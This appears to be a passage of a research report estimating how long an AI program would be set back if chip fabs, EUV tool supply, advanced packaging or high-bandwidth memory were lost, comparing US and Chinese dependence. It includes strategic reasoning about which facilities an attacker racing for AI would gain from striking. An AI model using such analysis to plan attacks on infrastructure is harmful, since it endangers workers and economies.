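Kremniy El, a Russian plant in Bryansk, is one of the few chip factories to have been attacked in wartime. Ukrainian drones hit it in October 2024 and again in January 2025. After the second attack, Russian state media reported that it had suspended work. That Ukraine attacked again suggests it thought the plant was still producing, or soon would be. But there are no reliable public figures for the plant's output before and after the attacks, so outsiders can't tell how long it took to recover. It also makes much older chips than a leading-edge fab, mostly for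 the military, and uses very different equipment. Sanctions make its tools harder to replace, but their age makes them easier to find secondhand. The case shows that a government at war will try to keep a useful chip plant running, but it doesn't provide a recovery time that could apply to TSMC.

### Destroyed fabs

Nobody has lost an entire leading-edge fab, so estimates for that case rest on construction times. Wei's figures imply three to five years from the start of building to full output. This assumes that the owner can buy tools, hire experienced workers and build in peace. The first new chips would come sooner, perhaps after two to four years.

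In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated that the rest of the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace all of Taiwan's contract chipmaking. The estimate covers older chips as well as advanced ones, and three years is plausible only if companies can build many fabs at once. Some specialists expect it to take a decade or more, because they assume the world would also lose Taiwan's engineers.

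The cost of replacing a large loss also suggests that three years is optimistic. Tom's Hardware estimates that capacity for 20,000 wafers a month at a 2 nm-class node costs $25 billion to $35 billion. Replacing capacity for 100,000 wafers a month would cost $125 billion to $175 billion. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in total in 2026, so at that rate the replacement would take its whole investment budget for two to three years. Governments might pay, but toolmakers and construction firms would still need time to expand.

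A company could shorten the wait if it already had a building ready for tools. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that TSMC has nearly 20 fab projects under way worldwide. If one of these fabs had a finished building and the tools were available, the plans for Arizona suggest production could start there within one to two years. But TSMC was already counting on those fabs for growth, so it would expand less than planned.

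### How much depends on Taiwan

CNAS's estimate that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips includes the company's plants abroad. There seems to be no published figure for the share of AI chips made in Taiwan in late 2026. A rough estimate is possible from TSMC's accounts. In the second quarter of 2026 the company earned 3% of its wafer revenue from 2 nm chips, 30% from 3 nm and 33% from 5 nm, a category that includes the 4 nm chips it makes in Arizona. The other two nodes were still made only in Taiwan. Even if Arizona earned a fifth of the 5 nm revenue, which is probably generous, Taiwan would account for about 90% of TSMC's revenue from these three nodes:

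Taiwan's share of advanced chips ≈ 90% × 90% ≈ 81%

Taiwan probably makes at least four-fifths of the world's most advanced chips. Its share of the newest AI chips is likely higher, because Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's recent AI chips use TSMC's 3 nm node. The main exceptions are AI chips from Samsung and from China's own fabs.

TSMC's plants abroad could take over little of this production at first. The first Arizona fab makes 4 nm chips and was still ramping up in July 2026. The second is due to start making 3 nm chips in the third quarter of 2027, and the third is scheduled to receive its first tools that September. TSMC's second Japanese fab should start making 3 nm chips in 2028. According to the investor site Roadshowing's summary of a TSMC call, about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nm and newer nodes will eventually be in the United States. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned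 investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion, but would not give a schedule.

None of these plants has much room for extra orders. CNAS reports that TSMC has delayed maintenance to run its 3 nm lines above planned capacity, that customers have booked its 2 nm output through 2028, and that they reserved all of the fourth Arizona fab's capacity before construction began. A plant abroad could therefore make more AI chips only by making fewer other chips. It might also depend on Taiwan for engineers, masks (the patterned plates that lithography tools project onto wafers) and advanced packaging. The proposed Texas fab would have its own mask shop, which suggests that TSMC wants at least some of its American plants to be more self-sufficient.

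Still, a small surviving share of production would shorten the setback considerably. A complete two-year halt in deliveries leaves a program 24 months behind. If its compute stock was due to grow 2.5× a year, the program is 18.5 months behind when 10% of planned deliveries continue, 14.6 months behind with 20%, and 11.6 months behind with 30%. These figures assume that the surviving fabs keep expanding at the planned rate, which they could not do if they also lost the tools or experts they need.

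If only some of Taiwan's fabs were lost, TSMC could shift more of its remaining capacity to AI chips. It already converts 5 nm tools to 3 nm production and moves work among its 7, 5 and 3 nm nodes. It could take capacity from smartphone chips, which brought in 22% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If AI chips used 60 of every 100 advanced wafers and an attack removed 30, the remaining 70 could still cover all the AI chips, but other products would get 10 wafers instead of 40. The AI program might then lose little beyond its planned growth.

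Switching to another manufacturer is harder, because engineers design a chip for one company's process. Wei told analysts in July that switching takes about five years, including the time to prepare new capacity, though he has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving. If Samsung or Intel had suitable capacity available, redesigning an existing chip might take only a year or two, but neither company could replace most of TSMC's output in that time.

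### How long it takes for the loss to be felt

By the earlier estimate from Epoch AI's figures, the loss of a fab takes a quarter or two to affect data centers, because chips from wafers that have already left the fab still have to be packaged, tested, assembled into servers, shipped and installed.

TSMC reported 87 days of inventory in the second quarter of 2026, up from 80 in the first. The company attributed the increase mainly to the start-up of 2 nm production, so much of the inventory is probably unfinished wafers rather than finished chips. If a fab were destroyed, the wafers inside it would be lost. They would help customers only if the fab had stopped and could resume work on them.

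Stocks of finished chips are probably small as well. Wei said that TSMC checks the progress of customers' data centers so that its chips don't end up in storage. This leaves AI companies with less protection against a sudden loss. A government could build up a reserve, although the chips would sit unused and quickly lose value.

If a program planned to grow its compute 2.5× a year and got all its new chips from the lost fabs, it would have half its planned compute 12 to 15 months after the attack. Recovery would take even longer to reach data centers, because the first new wafers also have to spend months in the fab.

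### Why an early loss matters more

A fab's loss does more harm early in a build-up because most of the chips the program needs don't exist yet. Suppose the stock grows 2.5× a year and a milestone needs a certain amount of compute. If the program is T years from having that amount when the fabs stop, and chips already in the pipeline keep arriving on schedule for p years, then by the time deliveries end it has:

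share of the compute needed = 2.5^−(T − p)

If T is less than p, the program reaches the milestone before deliveries stop. The table gives the share for pipelines of three and six months.

| Time left to the milestone when the fabs stop | Share of needed compute, three-month pipeline | Share of needed compute, six-month pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 80% | 100% |
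| 1 year | 50% | 63% |
| 2 years | 20% | 25% |
| 3 years | 8% | 10% |

A developer that ends up with 63% of the chips it wanted could borrow the rest from other users, or accept a training run that takes about 1.6 times as long. One with only 10% would need ten times as many chips. It might find some elsewhere in the country, and better algorithms would reduce the number it needs, but it would probably have to wait for production to recover. The same two-year halt could therefore delay a program by years if it is at the start of its build-up, but hardly affect one a few months from its goal.

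Losing a single fab also matters less as the industry grows. TSMC expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, so a fab that provides a tenth of it now would provide less than a twentieth a year later. As production begins in Arizona and Japan, losing Taiwan's fabs would also remove a smaller share of the total. But until the new plants can make AI chips in large numbers, losing most of Taiwan's output would leave too few fabs elsewhere to continue the build-up at anything like its current pace.

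## Lithography tools, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory

The wartime planners in London reasoned that the earlier a target comes in the chain of production, the longer its loss takes to affect the front. The setback does not necessarily last longer too. If it did, losing the supply of lithography tools would set an AI program back longest, because chipmakers need the tools before a fab can open. Losing advanced packaging, which comes after the fab, would set it back least. Losing high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which memory makers produce in their own fabs, would fall somewhere in between.

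The evidence suggests that a stage's depth in the supply chain is a good guide to how soon its loss would affect the supply of AI chips, but not to how long the effect would last. Most production at these three stages takes place in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, so an attacker would usually have to strike a third country.

### Lithography tools

Lithography tools can print finer patterns with shorter-wavelength light. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts the smallest feature at about 13 nm for standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) tools and 30 nm for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, only Dutch and Japanese companies sell the lithography equipment essential for advanced chips. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* confirms that the Dutch company ASML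 is the only supplier of EUV tools.

ASML can expand production only slowly. It shipped 44 standard EUV tools in 2025. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 tools and planned to add 30% in 2027 and perhaps another 30% in 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) puts those totals at roughly 85 and 110 tools. ASML expects demand to exceed even that, and some customers already want to place orders for 2030.

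If ASML stopped making tools, fabs would keep working with the ones they already have. About 300 EUV tools were in use in March 2026, according to Kandek (2026), in notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel. Deliveries should bring that to about 350 by the end of the year. If deliveries then stopped for two years, chipmakers would have 350 tools instead of a planned 545, or 64%. Two years without new AI chips would leave a program with only 16% of its planned stock. The tool shortage would be milder because the tool fleet is planned to grow more slowly than the chip stock, by about 25% a year.

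The shortage would also take time to affect chip production. In the Arizona projects, the planned time from the first tools to volume production ranges from about nine months to two years, so new fabs would keep opening for a while after the last tool delivery.

AI chipmakers could meanwhile take over tools that now serve other products. Kandek's notes put the requirement at about 3.5 EUV tools for each gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips made in a year, including their memory. The 32 million H100 equivalents estimated earlier for 2026 would fill about 26 one-gigawatt sites:

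EUV tools working on AI chips ≈ 26 × 3.5 ≈ 90

That is about a quarter of the fleet, and probably an overestimate, because the newest chips do more computing per watt than those at that site. If AI compute grows 2.5× a year (1.65× from more chips and 1.5× from better ones) and no new tools are added, AI chips would need half the fleet after about 16 months and all of it after 33. Shortages would hit smartphone and computer makers first.

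Suppose governments let AI chips use at most half the fleet. The program would stay on schedule for 16 months, and after that its growth would come only from better chips. With growth down from 2.5× to 1.5× a year, the program would slip almost seven months every year. Later the slip would be closer to four months a year, because AI chips would eventually have reached the half-fleet limit even if deliveries had continued. Three years after the last delivery, the program would be roughly seven to eleven months behind. This rough estimate ignores new manufacturing processes that would need new tools.

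It also assumes that the installed tools keep running, which is its weakest assumption. ASML took in €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrading them in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. An attack that stopped ASML from making new tools might also cut off parts and engineers. Rhodium Group expects tools without foreign service to degrade and eventually fail, but doesn't estimate how long that would take. If a tenth of the remaining tools failed each year, 350 would fall to about 255 in three years. If most failed within two years, the effect would be like losing nearly all the world's advanced fabs, and chipmakers would have no new tools to rebuild them.

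Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long it would take to replace ASML. Its expansion plans give a hint, since output is due to grow by almost half in 2026 with everything intact and customers eager to pay. If a rebuilt company started at a tenth of its old output and grew 50% a year, it would need almost six years to get back to 65 tools. The restart could be slower than that, or much faster, depending on whether engineers and drawings survived.

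### What China does without EUV tools

Export controls have imposed part of this loss on China, whose chipmakers cannot buy EUV tools or the most advanced DUV tools. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, still made 7 nm chips with DUV tools in 2022. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, it did so by splitting patterns too fine for one exposure into several coarser ones and printing them on top of one another.

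Every extra exposure takes tool time and is another chance to spoil the chip. Suppose a chip has 20 fine layers, each of which needs one EUV exposure or four DUV exposures, and each exposure ruins 0.5% of the chips:

EUV: 0.995^20 ≈ 90% of chips survive

DUV: 0.995^80 ≈ 67% of chips survive

These numbers are invented, but real costs follow the same pattern. Rhodium Group finds that SMIC can't move below 7 nm without losing significant yield. TSMC's capacity below 7 nm is already more than 11 times the 7 nm capacity of SMIC and Huawei combined.

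China's output of AI chips has grown nonetheless. An American official put Huawei's limit for 2025 at 200,000 advanced AI chips, and Huawei aimed to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Rhodium Group estimates that in 2027 China could make enough processor dies for 1.2 million Huawei chips in a bad case and over 6 million in a good one. The good case assumes a 50% yield and the use of half of all 7 nm capacity for these dies. That output would roughly match the number of Blackwell chips Nvidia shipped in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

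But each Chinese chip is less powerful. Feith, an advocate of export controls, testified in June 2026 that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He has an interest in showing that the controls work, but Rhodium Group also found Huawei behind. The leading Huawei system in its comparison needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power.

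A country without EUV tools can still make large numbers of AI chips, but yields will be much lower, and the chips will use much more energy and perform much worse. Without EUV, a chipmaker such as TSMC could probably do better than SMIC, because it has more experience and better tools, but it would still have to go back to processes like the 7 nm node it introduced in 2018.

China has made much less progress in replacing the EUV tools themselves. CSIS cites reports that Huawei was testing a prototype and aimed for volume production in 2027. In March 2026, Kandek judged that Chinese EUV tools were still in the laboratory at best. Chinese toolmakers have done better with other equipment. Rhodium Group reports that the five largest increased their sales in China by an average of 36% a year over the seven quarters after mid-2024, while sales by the five leading foreign companies fell slightly.

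China's experience with export controls is an imperfect guide to the effects of an attack, because the controls arrived gradually and never cut off everything. Foreign companies still supply about three-quarters of China's chipmaking equipment, and ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. China also obtained chips it could not make. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that illicit production at TSMC gave China the equivalent of about a million H100s. A sudden and complete loss would give a country less time to stockpile and find substitutes.

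The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would force Dutch and Japanese companies to stop servicing controlled tools in Chinese fabs. If it passed, it could make the comparison closer, since China's fabs might show how long advanced tools last without their makers' servicing.

### Advanced packaging

Packaging is the last stage before a finished chip, so losing it would reduce the supply of finished chips almost at once. According to CNAS, almost all the leading AI chips depend on one TSMC method, called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan. Other companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States offer similar methods on a smaller scale.

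In CoWoS, the processor dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* notes that conventional packaging can't fit enough connections for a modern AI chip. If TSMC's packaging lines stopped, finished chips would run short within weeks, or a few months at most, even if every fab kept running.

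If packaging halted, the fabs could keep making processor dies and store them for later. Epoch AI describes Nvidia chips at the end of September 2025 whose processor dies were complete but still waiting for memory and packaging. If packaging stopped for six months while the fabs kept making dies at a constant rate, rebuilt lines that could package 50% more dies than the fabs make would clear the backlog in a year. A lost fab would leave no stored dies to package later. However, TSMC would probably switch some wafers to phone chips rather than make dies that nobody could package, so the catch-up would be only partial.

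Packaging capacity also seems to grow faster than fab capacity. CNAS dates the packaging shortage to 2023, while Epoch AI, whose data start in 2024, finds it was worst in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC's expansion then eased the shortage during 2025, even though AI chip production was growing very fast. *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (techsoda, 2026) cites figures from the market researcher TrendForce, which forecast monthly capacity of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers by the end of 2026. The gap between supply and demand should shrink from about 20% to 10% over the year. This suggests that a company with the tools, staff and a suitable building could add a lot of capacity in one to two years, though replacing everything at once would probably take longer.

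Substitutes exist, but chip designers would have to adapt to them. Intel connects dies with small silicon bridges instead of one large silicon layer, and has already used the method to join HBM to processors. Moving an AI chip to Intel's method would mean redesigning and retesting the package, which could take about a year, and Intel would need enough capacity. A designer could also put less memory or fewer dies in each package, but this would reduce performance.

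Huawei's chips combine processor dies with HBM, so Chinese companies have evidently found a way to package them without relying on TSMC. Rhodium Group attributes the limits on China's AI chip output to low yields and a shortage of HBM, which suggests that packaging was easier to replace than advanced processor dies or memory.

### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is made of stacked dies of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. Only three companies make HBM at scale. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, have about 85% of the market, according to Rhodium Group. Micron, an American company that makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, has the rest.

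According to Kandek's notes, a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest AI chips needs 170,000 wafers of memory (DRAM) and 55,000 wafers of 3 nm processors. CNAS reports that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. So for every gigabyte of HBM that manufacturers gain by shifting production, they make three to four fewer gigabytes of memory for phones and computers.

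If HBM production stopped, memory already in the pipeline would last weeks or perhaps a few months, and then no new AI chips of the usual kind could be made. New memory fabs take about as long to build as other fabs, which is two to four years and sometimes more, according to CNAS. Memory makers are also cautious about building them. The industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, but repeated gluts bankrupted so many that only three main ones remain. Those three cut investment in 2023 and 2024 while they were losing money, so few new fabs are about to open.

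As with fabs, a surviving producer would help a great deal. After a three-year halt, a program that had expected 2.5× growth would be about 21 months behind if 15% of planned deliveries had continued, compared with 36 months if none had. The survivor could also convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, though it would still need the equipment and skill to stack the dies.

Designers could use older or slower memory instead, but chips would then spend more time waiting for data. To produce a token for one user, an AI chip generally has to read all the model's parameters from memory. The H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so a model with 50 billion one-byte parameters could produce at most 67 tokens a second for that user. The Ascend 950PR, which Huawei announced for 2026, has Huawei-designed memory that delivers 1.6 trillion bytes a second, which would allow at most 32. An operator can serve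 many users each time the chip reads the parameters. Slow memory hurts training less because training usually does more arithmetic on each number it reads. According to Feith, the 950PR still falls short of the H100, which dates from 2022.

The United States banned exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. Five months later, RAND reported that Chinese firms had stockpiled enough for the next few years. In August 2026, Rhodium Group called the stockpiles limited and expected memory to cap China's output of finished AI chips. Both could be right, because a stockpile that would last three years at 200,000 chips a year would run out in one if production rose to 600,000.

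China's leading memory maker, CXMT, is about two to three years behind in ordinary DRAM, and its share of world capacity has risen from 10% to over 16% since 2024. It is further behind in HBM. It planned to mass-produce HBM3, which SK Hynix began making in 2022, in 2026, but Rhodium Group considers its ability to do so unproven. China therefore seems closer to replacing foreign HBM than foreign EUV tools, but it has not replaced foreign HBM quickly, even with a strong DRAM industry and several years' warning.

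### Why the tightest stage need not give the longest setback

The scarcest part may not be the one that would take longest to replace, though the two are easy to confuse because a shortage raises prices and attracts attention. Suppose that each month the industry can make processor dies for 110,000 chips, package 100,000 and supply memory for 90,000. Memory then limits output to 90,000 chips. Losing a tenth of memory production would cut output by 9,000 chips a month, while losing a tenth of packaging capacity would not reduce it. Losing all of either would stop output completely, and the setback would then depend on how long the lost capacity took to restore.

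The bottleneck can change. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. They could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but packaging and HBM had few other buyers to outbid. By 2026 the packaging shortage was easing, but memory and processor wafers were both short, and fabs still took as long to build. According to CNAS, on March 24 an OpenAI executive named memory as the bottleneck, and a Broadcom manager named TSMC's capacity.

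The 2026 memory shortage, the worst that one Micron executive had seen in 25 years, is weak evidence of how long a complete loss of supply would last. The price of some DRAM rose over 600% in 2025, and the head of SK Hynix thinks the shortage could last until 2030, meaning that supply may stay below rapidly growing demand. Manufacturers are producing more HBM during the shortage. Even if new fabs ended it next year, replacing a lost fab would still take years.

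Cost is also a poor guide to how long each component's factories would take to replace. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Processor dies stayed at 13% to 14%, but the fabs that make them would take about as long to replace as memory fabs, and probably longer than packaging lines.

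| Stage | Main producers in 2026 | When AI chip output would suffer | Time to replace or add capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography tools | ASML, Netherlands: all | Probably after a year or more, if installed tools keep working | Unknown, probably many years for a new supplier |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Taiwan: most | Within weeks or a few months | Probably one to two years to add capacity |
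| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea: about 85%; Micron, United States: about 15% | Within weeks or a few months | Two to four years or more for a new fab |

Over three years, losing all HBM would set a program back by up to 36 months, compared with perhaps seven to eleven months for losing the supply of new EUV tools. Losing EUV supply would be worse than losing HBM if the tools already in the fabs also failed for lack of service, because chipmakers would then lose advanced processors and much of their advanced memory together. The setback from a lithography cutoff therefore depends more on how long chipmakers can keep their existing tools running than on how many new ones ASML would have made.

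## How American and Chinese dependence differs

The United States and China buy from, or compete with, the same few chip suppliers, but losing one of those suppliers would delay their AI programs by different amounts. Two programs have asymmetric dependence on a facility when its loss sets one back longer than the other. An attacker that wants to win a race needs such an asymmetry, because equal setbacks leave the gap between the programs unchanged. It also has to check that its own program wouldn't be the one set back longer.

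### China's share of the world's compute

Estimates of China's compute differ mainly because analysts count different things. Epoch AI puts China's share of the computing power delivered since 2022 at 10%. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays the same data, adds that China received 18% of the chips by number, so its chips are slower on average. The American share of new compute was 60–63% a year in 2022–2024, then rose to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

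ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the compute that Chinese companies can use, source by source:

| Source | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented remotely, in data centers abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

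The total is about 2.8 million chips, or 14% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Without the rented chips, it is 1.8 million, or 9%. ChinaTalk separately estimated how many chips Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million. The match is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

Other estimates are both higher and lower. CSIS forecast that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million, which gives China about a quarter of the two countries' total. China's share of computing power would be smaller, because the forecast counts only the number of chips. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026, and thinks that renting from American cloud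 companies could add more than 60% to what China owns. The amount of smuggled compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that it totaled 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

The July 2026 model of strikes on AI compute lowers China's share from about 14% to 9% by the date of the strike, assuming that governments will by then have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and renting. Restrictions have since tightened. On November 16, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia's chips through data centers abroad, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The president of the Chinese technology company Tencent said that the rule "sets everyone back in China". The next day,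 Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. How much rented compute China will lose depends on enforcement, so 9% is a reasonable guess for a strike some years away but may be too low for today.

### What the American program depends on

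The United States mostly controls its very large stock of AI chips but not its supply of new ones. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, although some of it is in other countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put Google's share alone at roughly a quarter. That is about 5 million H100 equivalents, more than the high end of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China.

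New chips for this stock depend on TSMC, and most of their memory comes from South Korea. La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*, a summary of Stanford University's AI Index 2026, reports that American firms also rely partly on Taiwanese companies for assembly and testing.

Electricity supply is also tight. Heffernan's market commentary *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centers will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. The shortage makes sites abroad more attractive, especially in the Gulf, and those sites create a dependence that the United States barely had before. After the war with Iran began, war insurance in the Gulf cost $5 million per $100 million of coverage by one estimate, 19 times the earlier price. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, returns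 on a data center in the United Arab Emirates are 1.7% below those in the United States if the war is short and 7.8% below if it is long. A long war also moves the Emirates from first to sixth among the ten countries compared. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* similarly argued in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow construction but probably wouldn't derail the buildout.

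### What the Chinese program depends on

China has much less compute than the United States, but more of its supply is domestic. By the spring of 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. This ranking uses the chips' rated speed, which may overstate their actual performance, and leaves out smuggled chips.

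Huawei leads in China but is small in the world market. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027, even on the generous assumption that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Part of the reason is the low yield at SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer. Heffernan cites a CNAS estimate that only 26% of SMIC's 7 nm chips work, compared with 90% at TSMC. He also reports that the memory maker CXMT has begun small-scale production of HBM3E, a newer type of HBM than it had planned for 2026. If CXMT can increase its output, that would ease Huawei's tightest constraint, the supply of memory.

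Beijing seems willing to accept less compute now in return for less dependence later. About 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong in November awaiting permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so these chips equal a third of the compute ChinaTalk counts inside the country. Two sources told Reuters that regulators had instructed new state-funded data centers to use only domestic chips.

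China's best models may still depend on foreign chips more than the totals suggest. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest they were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed China to buy these chips. If that is right, the most advanced Chinese developers rely on smuggled or rented chips, while Chinese-made chips are used more for everyday work.

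Power supply is China's greatest strength. Rhodium Group calculates that in 2030 the country could power 280 gigawatts of data centers, more than twice the American figure, partly by running coal plants that now stand idle more than half the time. Because Huawei's systems are less efficient than Nvidia's, that would support about as much computing as 110 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. An attack that removed a few gigawatts would therefore set China back less than it would the United States, provided that the surviving grid could carry power to the clusters.

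### If Taiwan's fabs stopped

Suppose all fabs in Taiwan stop for two years. The United States starts with seven times as much compute as China, and both had planned to multiply their compute by 2.5 each year. Fabs elsewhere can still supply 10% to 20% of the new compute the American program expected. China had expected to get half of its new compute from its own fabs, which is roughly the domestic share of the chips already in the country, and the other half from Taiwan, directly or indirectly. The table shows each program's compute after the two years as a multiple of China's starting compute.

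| Program | Planned compute | Actual compute | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 10% of deliveries continue | 43.8 | 10.7 | 18.5 |
| United States, 20% continue | 43.8 | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| China, 50% continue | 6.3 | 3.6 | 7.1 |

The American program loses more than ten times as much compute as the Chinese one, and at least twice as much time. Its advantage shrinks from 7:1 to between 3:1 and 4:1. It is still well ahead because the chips it already has keep running.

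That existing stock can reverse the result for a capability that is close. If the capability needs only as much compute as the United States has on the day the fabs stop, the American program isn't delayed. China would otherwise have reached that amount a little over two years after that day. With the fabs stopped, it gets there about four months late if deliveries return to their old schedule after two years, and about eight months late if they don't. If Beijing waited to stop the fabs until American developers were nearly finished, it would therefore mostly delay its own program.

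China would also harm itself by losing the Taiwan-made chips it imports and smuggles. American cloud companies, suddenly short of chips, would probably take back the ones they rent to Chinese customers, and rented chips make up over a third of ChinaTalk's total.

American export controls hold back China's AI program today by denying it Taiwan-made chips, but they also leave China with less to lose if Taiwan's production stops. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that if China stops depending on Taiwanese manufacturing much sooner than the United States does, any disruption in Taiwan, natural or man-made, will hurt the United States far more than China.

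Different facts could make China the bigger loser in time as well. Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62%, well below the four-fifths estimated earlier from TSMC's accounts, probably because it counts a wider range of chips. But if 38% of American deliveries did continue, the American program would be only 9.6 months behind after two years. If China expected its own fabs to supply just a third of its new compute, which is their share when rented chips are included, it would be almost 11 months behind.

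The larger uncertainty is whether China's fabs would keep working. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would disrupt them less than Taiwan's, since a blockade would make production harder but only bombing would be likely to stop it. It also argues that China would be unlikely to gain much by capturing TSMC, because it would struggle to get the engineers to cooperate. The argument about production is persuasive for a short war, but in a long one Chinese fabs would use up their stocks of foreign parts and go without servicing, and Huawei would run out of foreign memory. If only a tenth of China's planned deliveries continued, China would be 18.5 months behind, the same as the United States in the worse case.

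In the wider economy, China looks more exposed. Epoch AI traced chips through tables of what each industry buys from the others and found China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in chip supply. A post on SemiWiki, a forum about the chip industry, describes a confidential 2022 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association which warned that losing Taiwan's chips could cut American output by 11%, and China's by more. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, an older report, nevertheless sees a potential advantage for China, because the United States would have no good way to respond. Supporting Taiwanese resistance could bring economic turmoil that American voters would not tolerate for long. A government can suffer more damage and still come out ahead if it can endure more, but relying on the threat of losing Taiwan's fabs is risky because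 neither side knows which would hold out longer.

### If each country lost its largest clusters

An attack on installed chips reverses the asymmetry. According to Epoch AI, one large Huawei data center has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center, which is in the United States. If the American site holds about 1.25 million H100 equivalents, the earlier estimate for a modern one-gigawatt cluster, Huawei's holds fewer than 90,000. If both sites stopped, the United States would lose about 14 times as much compute as China, but each country would lose a similar share of its national stock, around a twentieth. China's share would be somewhat smaller if its stock has grown quickly since ChinaTalk's count. Losing the same number of chips would hurt China much more, because its stock is much smaller.

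For larger losses, the speed of replacement matters most. Suppose each country loses half its compute. How far behind each one still is a year later depends on how fast it had been growing:

| Planned growth of the stock | Lag one year after losing half |
|---|---|
| 2.5× a year | 2.9 months |
| 2× a year | 5.0 months |
| 1.5× a year | 12 months |

No reliable figure shows how fast China's stock is growing in late 2026. The rising American share of new compute suggests that it is growing more slowly than America's, and the November rule will slow it further if enforcement works. China could also replace less of a loss from its own production. Huawei's output, at 4% of Nvidia's, would be about 1.3 million H100 equivalents even if Nvidia had made every AI chip sold in the world in 2026. Huawei supplies roughly three-quarters of China's home-made compute, so all Chinese companies together probably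 make no more than about 1.7 million a year. At that rate, replacing half a million H100 equivalents would take at least three and a half months of the country's entire output, while American buyers, at their 2026 share of world deliveries, receive that many in about a week.

The United States would lose more chips, but the loss would probably set China back longer. If Beijing admitted the H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong, though, China could immediately make up for the loss of half a million H100 equivalents. China also has more spare power than the United States. Heffernan estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can fill no more than about a tenth of China's data-center capacity by the end of 2026. His estimate is rough, and many of the empty halls may be unsuited to dense racks of AI chips. Still, if an attack wrecked buildings and spared the chips, China might be able to install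 them elsewhere sooner than an American company could.

National totals may also be the wrong comparison. CSIS argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up, and judges that it could already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. By this standard, China's setback would depend on how quickly its government could gather the remaining chips. Pooling would be politically harder in the United States, where private companies own the chips, but also less necessary, because Google or another large owner could carry on alone. CSIS acknowledges that pooling would no longer be enough for China later in the decade, when a single model may require millions of chips.

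### China's hold on materials

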